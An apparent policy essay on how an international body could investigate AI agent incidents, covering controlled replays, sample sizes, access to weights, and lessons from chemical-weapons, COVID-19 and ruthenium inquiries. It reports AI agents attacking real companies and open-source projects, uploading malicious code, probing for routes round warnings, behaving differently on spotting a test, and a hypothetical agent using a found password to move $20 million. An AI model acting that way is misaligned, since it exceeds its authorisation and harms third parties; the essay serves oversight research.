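Investigators should first replay the event with nothing changed, as a baseline for later tests. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI researchers complained in July 2025 that many tests for scheming by AI models lacked hypotheses and control conditions. The same mistakes would be worse in an inquiry that might assign blame.

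During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company while looking for a fictional one with a nearly identical name. In a later experiment, Anthropic restarted the model from the log and changed one piece of information at a time.

| Change to the log | Replays in which the model acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 67% |
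| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model had already written that it was real. Information about permission made a large difference, and most of the remaining 23% of replays involved only reading. The likely cause was therefore that the model assumed it had authorisation, and nobody could have established this cause from the log alone.

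A warning's effect also depends on when it comes. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came right before its next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. In the bank incident, a prohibition in the customer's original instructions might have had little effect by the time the agent found the password, hours later. That would affect how much blame the customer deserves for leaving it out.

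In October AISI (2026) published its own experiments on the open-source attack. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's work so far, edited to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But in Anthropic's replays of a different attack, one line stating that a server was live on the public internet stopped the same model from uploading malicious code by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route. These results may be compatible, because the attack, the wording and the position of the warning all differed. A team that had run only one of these experiments might have drawn too broad a conclusion about whether warnings work.

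Investigators can also pause a replay and ask the model why it is acting that way. The answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of cases that it had authorisation to enter the company's system, but always said it did not when Anthropic asked who had granted it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, and in 27% when it was told its answers would stay private. Such answers can suggest what to test next, but they are weak evidence of why the model acted as it did.

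### How many replays are enough

If an agent does something with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the probability is 1%, 100 runs give only a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour. Reaching 95% takes 299 runs.

AISI's figures show how much the answer depends on choosing the right rate. Seventeen of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5, and the other two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with other models.

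| Observed result | Rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 9 of 43 runs | 20.9% | 13 |
| All models, 10 of 122 runs | 8.2% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 of 35 runs | 2.9% | 104 |
| A behaviour with a 1% rate | 1% | 299 |

The overall rate combines results from seven models. An investigator who relied on that rate and stopped testing GPT-5.6 Sol after 36 runs would have only about a 65% chance of seeing an unsanctioned action. The Hacker News also points out that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions, so the difference between them is less certain than it looks.

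Even the overall rate is imprecise. If the runs were independent, 10 cases in 122 would be consistent with a true rate of about 4.5% to 14%, and the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 20 to 66. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task seem impossible within the rules. An investigator should start each replay in a clean environment and count runs with faulty prompts separately.

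Replays can begin at the start of the task or just before the act in question. The agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for between 10 and 34 hours, so 299 complete runs of even the shortest would take about four months on one machine, or four days on 30. Starting later takes much less time, but it measures only the chance of the act once an agent has reached that point. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the open-source attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the AISI log, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. In complete runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind only about 21% of the time. A report that gave the 83% figure without its starting point would badly mislead a court about how often the model attacks.

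### Why a failed replay does not disprove the event

Thirty-six replays without a theft would rule out, with 95% confidence, only theft rates above about 8%, so the agent could still have robbed the bank as a rare event.

In one documented case, one of Anthropic's internal research models broke into other organisations' systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. An investigator who ran ten such replays would have had a 57% chance of never seeing the model stop, although the log shows that it originally did.

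Test conditions may also differ from those of the incident. A website may have closed, the developer may have fixed the model, or the original agent may have had help. A single agent in a clean environment would not have the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged before and during the attack on Hugging Face, and might never find the same route.

Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Some may then behave better, which would hide the behaviour that investigators are looking for. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In all of those harmful runs, the model had correctly treated at least some of the situation as fake. Newer models did much the same, but in only about a third of runs. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so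 the real-world rate could be much lower.

A successful replay doesn't prove that the theft happened either, because the evidence for that has to come from the bank. Investigators should report the model version, the level of access, the starting point, the number of runs and the range of rates consistent with the result. They should also list the known differences from the original conditions and state who or what classified the outcomes. Anthropic used AI models for much of its classification, and it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. Investigators might then describe a failed replay as "no recurrence in 36 complete runs, with simulated bank servers".

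### The developer's premises, a secure enclave or a national institute

Testing at the developer's premises is the simplest arrangement, because the original software is there and the weights do not have to move. Terms of access have improved since the outside team's six days at OpenAI. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. But the company's engineers still operate the machines, so they could see the inspectors' questions or switch to another model between tests. Inspectors should therefore repeat the identity check at random times and mix their important questions with others.

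A secure enclave could reduce this dependence. It is a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so the machine's owner cannot ordinarily read it. It can also issue a signed statement of which software it has loaded. Inspectors could run their tests there without seeing the weights or showing the developer the tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests using enclaves to allow deeper access without exposing secrets. It also suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights, though producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

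Researchers have broken several enclave designs, often through physical access to the machine. The machine's location therefore still matters, because the developer has that access in its own building and the host has it anywhere else. An enclave also does not make the rebuilt conditions more realistic.

A national institute already has secure computers and staff who know how to test dangerous models. But AISI's incident shows that even an experienced institute can lose control of a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July to a misconfiguration in another outside tester's test environment.

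An institute can also lose access for political reasons. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI's director had already told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He added that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

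The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, so it depends less on the developer's goodwill. For an American model, though, testing on the developer's premises is most likely to work, with the American institute present and the international body choosing the tests. The institute could vouch for security and the body's staff for the result.

### When inspectors need the weights

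Developers can reasonably object that an inspectorate that held a model's weights would become a target for thieves. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards or monitoring, and nobody could recall the copy. Governments also worry about this. In June 2026, according to Kumari, the United States imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, and access stopped until it lifted them. A government that restricts who may use a model is unlikely to let an international body keep a copy.

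In most cases, inspectors would gain little from a copy of the model's weights. Without them, they can confirm that the theft happened, test whether a different instruction would have prevented it, and check a repair. Anthropic had unrestricted access to its own models, yet its clearest results came from editing logs and rerunning the models. It also examined its training data but could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reading of evidence. An outside team might look harder for an embarrassing cause, but having the weights would not guarantee an answer.

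Deeper access is justified when inspectors suspect that someone planted a hidden behaviour in the model or that the company substituted another model, or when the model's written reasoning persistently conflicts with its actions. Even then, inspectors need only run calculations on the weights, not take a copy away. The developer could let them inspect activations or fine-tune a temporary version on the developer's own machines, then delete that version in front of them.

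A slow connection can protect the weights during this work. If the test room could send out no more than one gigabyte a day, which is plenty for notes and results, a thief would need about five and a half years to send out a two-terabyte model, or 500 days after compressing it to a quarter of its size. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out.

### Models that anyone can download

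The theft objection does not apply when a developer has published the weights. Investigators can download the model, check the file against its published hash and carry out every kind of test in the table without permission. Barbados could do this on rented computers with help from the body's staff, even if the developer's home state refused to cooperate.

Investigators may struggle to establish which version of the model the operator ran. Someone may have fine-tuned it, removed its safeguards or compressed it to run on cheaper machines, and the only copy of that version may be on a rented server. The preservation order sent to the cloud provider should therefore cover the model file as well as the records.

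If the provider has saved the altered file, investigators can run it and the published version under the same conditions. If the published model refuses to use the password in 299 runs and the altered one uses it in most of them, the alteration very probably made the theft possible. If both use it equally often, the person who altered the model has a better defence, and the developer that published it has more to explain. Without the altered file, tests on the published model can show only how the operator's model behaved before it was altered.

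## Sending a fact-finding mission and reaching a finding

A fact-finding mission is a temporary team sent to gather evidence about one event. Somebody has to decide before it leaves who may send it, what it may ask, who belongs to it and what the host must show it, and after it returns, how much proof is enough and who publishes the result. Governments and international bodies faced these choices when investigating chemical attacks in Syria and the origin of COVID-19, and some of their decisions badly limited what investigators could find out.

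### Four inquiries into chemical attacks in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström had arrived in Damascus three days earlier to investigate other allegations, after about five months of negotiation over access.

The UN secretary-general can open such an inquiry without a Security Council vote under a 1987 General Assembly resolution, which the Council endorsed in 1988. He told the team to turn to Ghouta, and on 16 September the United Nations (2013) published the team's finding that rockets had delivered sarin there. The team could determine whether chemical weapons had been used but had no authority to investigate who was responsible, as IPS's *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013) explained.

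The mission's report described the rockets' dimensions, markings and direction of flight. Human Rights Watch used the directions to trace the rockets to a Syrian army base, but two American weapons analysts replied that the rockets could not have flown that far. Because the mission's mandate was narrow, people who had not examined the site were left to argue about who was responsible.

Three more inquiries followed, with different powers.

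| Inquiry | Who set it up | Could it name a perpetrator? | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission, 2013 | The secretary-general | No | A few hours at each site |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | The OPCW's director-general | No | It depends on the host for access |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 to 2017 | The Security Council | Yes | The Council had to renew it |
| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), from 2019 | A majority of the OPCW's member states | Yes | Syria refused to deal with it |

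The Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, was the first of these bodies that could name those responsible. A lessons-learned study by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, calls that mandate unique among the two organisations' past investigations of chemical weapons use. Russia and the United States both supported the mechanism's creation, according to Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, but Russia turned against it after investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks.

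On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported it (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*). Two days later the mechanism blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Further attempts to extend the mandate failed, and the mechanism closed on 17 November.

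In June 2018 the members of the OPCW, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The resulting team, the IIT, can examine only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the joint mechanism reached no conclusion. This excludes the Ghouta attack because it happened before the Fact-Finding Mission existed, as The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused* points out. The IIT is still working, and the OPCW (2026) published the team's fifth report in January.

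An AI body's director should be able to send a mission without a vote, as the UN secretary-general and the OPCW's director-general can. The mission should also be allowed to investigate who caused an incident as well as whether it happened, because the same records often show both. A network address that proves a break-in may also identify the developer. Governments might accept this more easily if the body left decisions about legal responsibility to others. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, for example, establishes who did what, but it can't convict anyone or declare a state in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI mission should also have funding and a term that continue after its report, so that a government that dislikes the findings can't close it by blocking a renewal.

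### China's say over the COVID-19 team

In May 2020 WHO's member states asked its director-general to look for the source of the COVID-19 virus, partly through field missions. That July, WHO and China agreed that Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, international experts would review and build on them, and China would have to agree to the choice of those experts. The joint team had 17 Chinese members and 17 from elsewhere.

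One of the international members was Peter Daszak, whose organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had funded research on bat viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Few outsiders knew the subject or the institute better. But one hypothesis was that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, so he was helping to judge his own collaborators. WHO could have drawn on his knowledge by interviewing him as a witness instead.

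The IIT took more care over this when it investigated an attack on Douma, a town near Damascus. The OPCW (2023) reports that the team hired ten outside experts and specialists. The toxicologist and two specialists in how objects fall and fly had not previously worked on the incident, so they had no earlier opinion to defend. The team also used a different laboratory from the Fact-Finding Mission.

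### Two weeks to reach Douma

The attack on Douma took place on 7 April 2018, while the Syrian army was retaking the town from rebels. OPCW staff began checking news reports and social media at once and rated the allegation highly credible. The Syrian government, which denied the attack, itself asked for a mission on 10 April.

| Date | Step | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2018 | The OPCW mobilises nine inspectors and two interpreters | 2 |
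| 14 April 2018 | The team enters Syria | 7 |
| 21 April 2018 | It makes its first visit to a site in Douma | 14 |
| 1 March 2019 | The Fact-Finding Mission reports | 328 |
| 27 January 2023 | The IIT attributes the attack to the Syrian air force | 1,756 |

The second week of delay was largely due to safety concerns. Syria said it could protect the inspectors only together with Russian military police. On 18 April a crowd confronted a UN security party in Douma, and someone shot at the party and set off a grenade. By the time the inspectors arrived, residents had buried the dead, so the team could not examine any bodies (OPCW, *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission*, 2019).

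Some apartments in the building where most of the victims had died were locked, and the Syrian officials with the team said they had no authority to force the doors. A mission to an AI developer could easily meet the same obstacle if the engineer on duty can't open an account. The access agreement should therefore require the host to send someone with the legal power to open locked rooms and accounts.

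Where interviews take place also matters. The Fact-Finding Mission spoke to 39 witnesses, only 13 of them in Damascus. Syria complained about the others, and the OPCW (2019) answered that its mandate allowed it to collect evidence in any country. The IIT later received reliable indications that medical staff and rescuers had faced threats. Employees of an AI company face much milder pressure, but they too will probably speak more freely away from the office and without the company's lawyers present.

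The international members of the COVID-19 mission spent four weeks in China in January and February 2021, the first two in quarantine. Their visit to the Wuhan Institute of Virology lasted about three and a half hours, which is enough time to talk with the scientists but not to audit laboratory records.

### Blood samples from Ghouta and patient records from Wuhan

The UN team at Ghouta worked during a daily five-hour ceasefire. It spent two hours in one suburb and five and a half in two others, and a sniper fired on its convoy. It still collected blood from 34 survivors. Inspectors kept the samples in their possession or under seal until they reached the Netherlands, and two laboratories then tested them separately. One laboratory found signs of sarin in 31 samples and the other in 29.

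Two teams could analyse copies of an AI company's logs using the same method, without seeing each other's results until both had finished. This would help reveal mistakes by AI models used as analysts, though less so if both teams used the same model.

Local doctors presented 80 survivors, chosen mainly for severe symptoms, and the team picked 36 of them to examine. This was a sensible way to find out whether anyone had used sarin, but it was poorly suited to measuring how many people sarin had harmed. The 91% positive rate in one laboratory therefore does not mean that sarin had reached 91% of the people in the area. A bank that sends investigators its most alarming log entries creates the same bias.

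Evidence often reaches investigators through other people. In the Douma inquiry, witnesses handed over some samples they had collected themselves. The OPCW kept these and weighted them partly by how directly they had come from the person who took them. An AI mission should likewise keep a log leaked by an employee, but give it less weight than one that inspectors had copied themselves.

The team in Wuhan had trouble mainly with getting data. According to Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, it asked for individual records of 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019, but the Chinese side supplied only summaries and its own analysis. Chinese researchers had also gone through about 76,000 earlier medical records, picked out 92 possible cases and then ruled them all out. The international members could not repeat the selection to check whether it had been too strict.

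When a developer offers a summary of its agent's activity, investigators who use it are relying on the company's classification of that activity. The terms of an AI mission should therefore let investigators redo the classification from the individual records.

### What counts as enough proof

The UN team found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin at Ghouta. Its final report, in December 2013, kept that wording, as EA WorldView's *The Conclusions of the Final Report of the UN Mission* shows, but used weaker wording for places where the team had less evidence. For the town of Saraqeb, for example, the team wrote only that the evidence suggested small-scale use.

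The OPCW's teams apply a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is too low for a criminal conviction but can justify a criminal investigation. The Fact-Finding Mission takes "reasonable grounds" to mean a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, that tends to show the event happened. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard.

With a single threshold, a barely sufficient case and an overwhelming one get the same label, and readers learn little about cases that fall short. In June 2024 the OPCW (2024) announced that it had no reasonable grounds to find that anyone had used toxic chemicals as a weapon in two incidents in 2017. It cited contradictory reports and a lack of accurate information, which means that the attacks may or may not have happened. Someone who read only the conclusion could easily think the OPCW had ruled them out.

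The COVID-19 team used a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely". It rated spread through an intermediate animal as likely to very likely and a laboratory incident as extremely unlikely. The scale was more informative than a threshold, but the team had not seen the laboratory records that could have supported such a confident rating of the laboratory hypothesis.

### The dispute over Douma

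The Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in Douma. Syria and Russia maintained that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), an internal assessment by an OPCW inspector appeared in May 2019 on the website of a group of academics critical of the official account. The inspector thought it more likely that the two chlorine cylinders had been placed by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. Another inspector objected that managers had overstated the chemical evidence in a draft.

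The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, responded in *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019). He said the inspector had been a liaison officer who helped the team temporarily, and that the team had considered his views. He added that three outside experts, working separately and with different methods, had all reached the conclusions in the final report. Arias also said the inspector's assessment pointed to a possible culprit. Identifying culprits was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, so he had arranged to send the assessment to the IIT.

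The point about the mandate is weaker than the one about the experts. Whether a cylinder fell from the air is a question about what happened, and the Fact-Finding Mission discussed the cylinder's path through the roof in its report. The answer was also the most important clue to who was responsible, since the rebels had no aircraft. By separating the question of what happened from the question of who did it, the OPCW's members made it look as though the organisation had dismissed a dissenting view on a technicality.

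The critics also made a fair complaint about presentation in *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, which objects that the team merged all the witness testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies, and considered no competing explanation.

The IIT considered four scenarios, one of them a staged attack, and asked Syria and Russia for evidence to support their version. It commissioned test drops of cylinders, and its experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories. It concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people. Arias told the Security Council that the evidence "refuted all other alleged scenarios", according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

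This answers the staging claim much better than the 2019 replies did. But it came almost four years after the first report, and by then nobody could test the cylinders again. Syria had told the OPCW in July 2021 that they had been destroyed.

In its first report, an AI mission should publish the rival explanations it tested and what would have been true under each. Any member who disagrees should be able to attach a short signed dissent, and the majority should answer it point by point. Some published dissents will be wrong and opponents will quote them anyway, but a leaked dissent does more damage because readers reasonably wonder what else the organisation has withheld.

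### Who signs and who publishes

The secretary-general sent the Ghouta report to the Security Council and the General Assembly at the same time, 26 days after the attack, and Syria had no say over the text.

The COVID-19 report, published on 30 March 2021, was a joint document, so the team's international and Chinese members both had to accept it. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international members, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory-leak hypothesis on condition that the report did not recommend specific studies of it. On the day of publication, WHO's director-general said he did not think the assessment of that hypothesis was extensive enough. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, complained about delays and missing data.

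A host can reasonably ask to correct errors and protect secrets in the draft report, just as states taking part in an air crash inquiry may comment on a draft, but it should not co-write the report. An AI body could give the developer and the governments concerned 14 days to comment, print their objections in an annex, and publish the report on a date announced when the mission began.

### SAGO and the work of weighing evidence

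In July 2021, China rejected WHO's plan for a second round of studies, which would have included laboratory audits. WHO then created a standing panel of 27 members, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). The joint team had gone to Wuhan to collect evidence, while SAGO's members mostly assess studies and data that others have produced and advise on what is missing.

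In its June 2025 report, SAGO found that most of the available evidence supported spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not investigate or rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China says it has shared what it had.

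In 2021 the joint team had called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely. SAGO's wording in 2025 was more cautious because it gave more weight to the absence of the laboratory records, which the joint team hadn't seen either, not because of new evidence of a leak. A separate panel can do this more easily because its members have not spent weeks negotiating with the host and have no field work of their own to defend.

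However, a panel cannot make up for a failure to collect evidence. SAGO could only repeat requests that China had already declined. Its members also disagreed, and one resigned shortly before publication. Three others asked WHO to remove their names from the report.

An AI body needs both a fact-finding mission and a separate panel to reach the finding. The mission would collect records, run replays and write up the facts. The panel, which would take no part in that work, would decide what the facts supported. It could also send the mission back for a particular log or test while the evidence still existed. This would take longer than letting the mission judge its own work, perhaps by a month, so urgent warnings should not have to wait for the panel.

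### People for an AI mission

The outside inquiry at OpenAI had three investigators, and the Douma mission started with 11 people. An AI mission would probably need about eight, who between them could:

- copy servers and trace activity through network records
- rebuild an agent's software and run controlled replays
- design samples and calculate error rates
- interview engineers, victims and frightened employees
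- explain the damaged system, such as a bank's payment network
- deal with the host country's courts and privacy law.

Most people who can rebuild an agent's software have worked for a large developer or accepted money or free computing from one. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people have this skill and 70 of them are each tied to one of five developers, with 14 per developer. Excluding everyone with an industry tie would leave 30 candidates, many of whom would be busy, while excluding only those tied to the developer under investigation would leave 86. Real ties overlap, but the narrower rule is clearly more practical for a mission.

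Ties to a rival are also a problem, since a rival gains from a damning report. A mission can manage these conflicts by mixing people with different ties and letting none of them work alone on a piece of evidence. Everyone should declare any strong public statements about the developer, as well as employment, shares, grants, free computing and job applications from the past few years. Former employees with shares need particular attention because the finding could change the value of their savings.

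The panel can be stricter and exclude anyone with a current tie to any developer, because its members have to understand evidence but don't have to produce it. Air accident investigators, statisticians, retired judges and hospital safety specialists could fill most of the seats, along with a few AI researchers from universities that take no money from developers.

Governments employ many of the best digital investigators, and lending them to the body would be cheap. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on staff lent by governments. American intelligence used its work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications, and press reports of this in 1999 ruined the commission's reputation. The UN replaced it with one that employed its own inspectors.

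The temptation would be at least as great in an AI case. An agent's log may describe an unrepaired software flaw that an intelligence agency could use at once. The body should therefore pay its own core staff and use staff on loan from governments only for particular tasks, in pairs from different countries. It should also report any such flaw to the software's maker immediately, so that the information soon loses its value to spies.

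### Five levels of confidence

The panel could give each part of a finding one of five ratings. There is precedent for this. The UN varied its wording in 2013, and in 2016 the joint mechanism called evidence overwhelming, substantial or sufficient.

| Rating | What it requires | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Independent records agree, and no rival explanation fits them | The money left on the stated date |
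| Probable | Good evidence supports it, and rival explanations fit clearly worse | A certain model ran the agent |
| Possible | The evidence fits, but fits a rival about as well | The customer wanted the theft |
| Undetermined | A record that would decide the matter is missing, and the panel names it | The developer's staff knew of the risk |
| Refuted | A reliable record contradicts it | The agent attacked no other bank |

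The panel should rate each finding separately, because a single rating for the whole incident would hide important differences. For example, the panel might regard a theft as established but have no idea who was responsible. Each member should write down their ratings before the panel discusses them, and the report should show how much those ratings differed.

The panel needs more confidence when its finding could have more serious consequences. Other banks can change their passwords in response to a possible threat, and will lose little if it proves false. A developer could lose customers if the panel names it, so that should require at least a probable finding. Accusing a state of ordering an attack could start a conflict, so the panel should do so only when it considers the matter established.

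### Why did the agent move the money?

Suppose a mission has established the following facts. An accounting firm in Bridgetown told its agent to make a client's books match the bank's records by five o'clock and to "close every gap". The books showed $20 million more than the bank did. The agent found a bank administrator's password, left over from an old audit, in a shared folder. It entered the payment system and transferred $20 million of the bank's own money to the client's account.

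The cause could be the model's behaviour, the instructions, the agent's permissions or decisions people made earlier. The mission replays the task 100 times unchanged, then 100 times with each of three changes. The figures are invented.

| Change | Replays with the transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| A different developer's model, with the same tools | 4 |
| "Report every gap" instead of "close every gap" | 31 |
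| No password in the folder | 0 |

**Model behaviour.** The other model hardly ever made the transfer, so the password and the instruction did not make it inevitable. This model's tendency to treat a found password as permission was an important part of the cause. The comparison does not explain where that tendency came from, because the two models differ in many ways. Investigators would need the training records to find that out.

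**Instructions.** The wording also raised the rate by 31 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. But the mission has to explain one transfer, and the wording may not have made the difference in that case. Dividing the increase by the original rate gives a rough estimate of the chance that it did. Here, 31 divided by 62 is 50%, so if the replays resemble the original conditions, there is at least an even chance that the milder wording would have prevented this transfer. The same calculation for the model gives 58 divided by 62, or about 94%.

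No transfer occurred in any replay without the password, so the password was necessary, or nearly so, for the $20 million transfer. That doesn't make the person who left it there the main culprit, because misplaced passwords are common in offices and most people who find one don't use it to move money.

**Human decisions.** Nine days earlier, a manager at the firm had switched off a prompt that asked staff to approve the agent's actions on outside systems. Replays can show that the agent would have triggered the prompt, but not how staff would have answered, so the mission checks the firm's records. In the month before the change, staff had approved 212 of 214 requests, most within five seconds. They might well have approved the transfer too, although a request involving $20 million could have made someone stop and read it.

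The replay results can't be divided into shares of blame. The three changes cut the rate by 58, 31 and 62 points, which adds up to 151, but there were only 62 points to remove. The transfer needed several conditions at once, and removing any one of them could have prevented it.

The panel could then rate each cause separately. It might find it established that the agent used the misplaced password, probable that the model's behaviour was a cause, possible that the instruction made the difference, and possible that the approval prompt would have stopped the transfer. Whether the developer had seen this behaviour in its own tests would remain undetermined until the mission obtained the test results and the staff messages about them. A court could decide who should pay based on these findings and on what the firm, the bank and the developer had each promised to do.

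## Establishing an incident without the home state's cooperation

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told colleagues abroad that it had found ruthenium-106 in the city's air, a radioactive metal produced in nuclear reactors. Laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported it later that day. The amounts were too small to harm anyone, but the air normally contains no detectable ruthenium-106, so a large quantity had evidently escaped somewhere. On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for measurements and possible sources. All of them sent data, but none declared an accident or said it knew of a source.

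Scientists had to trace the cloud with little help from the country it probably came from. Investigators of an AI incident would be in a similar position if the home state refused to answer questions or admit inspectors.

### From air filters to the southern Urals

In 2019, Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues published *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, which compiles more than 1,120 measurements of ruthenium in the air and about 200 of ruthenium that had settled on the ground, taken at about 330 places. The paper estimates the release at 250 terabecquerels, nearly 500 times the ruthenium-106 released by a 1993 explosion at a Siberian reprocessing plant.

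Romania supplied the most useful readings because it had dozens of stations and measured the air several times a day, while most countries changed their filters once a week. Its data showed a short-lived cloud crossing the country from east to west. Many stations detected it at once, so it must have travelled far enough to spread across hundreds of kilometres. The team then used weather records to calculate the paths the air had taken. Two of them passed very close to Mayak, a large Russian nuclear complex in the southern Urals, on 25 or 26 September.

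Chemistry narrowed down the type of accident. A damaged reactor would have released many other radioactive substances, but the filters held none except traces of a related form, ruthenium-103. Ruthenium-103 loses half its radioactivity in 39 days and ruthenium-106 in 372, so the ratio between them halves about every 44 days. The ratio on the filters indicated that the fuel had left a reactor only 530 to 590 days earlier. Most reprocessing plants wait at least four years, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). Mayak had a reason to process fuel sooner, because it was making a powerful radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy that was very hard to produce from older fuel.

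*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) reports that ruthenium on an air filter from Vienna matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, and not ruthenium from the production of weapons plutonium. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from such reactors.

### What Russia disputed and what remained unproven

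Mayak Production Association denied being the source. It pointed out that the highest readings came from Romania and Slovakia, about 3,000 kilometres away, and argued that an accident during reprocessing would have released dozens of other substances.

The first argument fails because stations ran their filters for different lengths of time. If a cloud passes in one day, a filter that runs for a week also draws in six days of clean air, which cuts its average reading to a seventh of that day's level. Once Masson and colleagues put all the readings on a seven-day basis, Romania no longer stood out. The second argument does not account for the ruthenium that turns into a gas during reprocessing and separates from the other substances. Russian officials also suggested that a satellite had burned up, but mountain stations recorded less ruthenium than nearby stations lower down, and space agencies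 reported no missing satellite.

Russia had a better argument in the soil around Mayak. A French campaign group took eight samples there in December 2017, none closer than about 16 kilometres from the plant, and only one had a raised level. Masson and colleagues concede that the deposits were smaller than one might expect after a major release. They call Mayak a "possible candidate" for the source.

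A Russian nuclear institute set up an international commission on the ruthenium-106 leak, which met twice in 2018. A French participant told Physics Today that all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region and the Russian members disagreed. But Sweden's regulator said the available data could not verify any of the suspected sources (Dalton (2018), in *Commission Has Failed To Pinpoint Source Of Ru-106 Leak, Says Sweden's SSM*). European regulators formally asked Russia about taking measurements on site and did not get a positive answer (ENSREG, *2017*).

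Later studies mostly point to Mayak, but their estimates of the release range from 130 to 1,100 terabecquerels, according to Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues, in *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release*. No country has declared the release. On the five-level scale suggested for an AI panel, the release would count as established, Mayak's involvement as probable, and what went wrong inside the plant as undetermined.

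### What outsiders could collect after an AI incident

Countries that did not need Russia's permission to share their results were already running air filters when the radioactive ruthenium cloud arrived. Banks, cloud companies and network operators also keep records before anyone knows of an incident, and many of these organizations are outside the AI developer's home state. Their records are easier to fake than ruthenium evidence, because nobody can change the rate at which ruthenium decays.

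| Evidence | Did it happen? | Which model did it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' records | Usually | Only if the agent left an identifying key, name or address | Rarely |
| Cloud and network records | Can confirm the victim's account | May identify the customer, and sometimes the model | Only if the agent's instructions were on a rented server |
| Text and code left behind | Supporting evidence | A clue, but easy to imitate | Sometimes, if the agent wrote down a plan |
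| Employees | Yes, if they saw records of it | Often | Staff decisions, more than the model's behaviour |
| Satellite, power and chip data | No | No | No |
| Government intelligence | Often | Sometimes | May reveal an order to attack |

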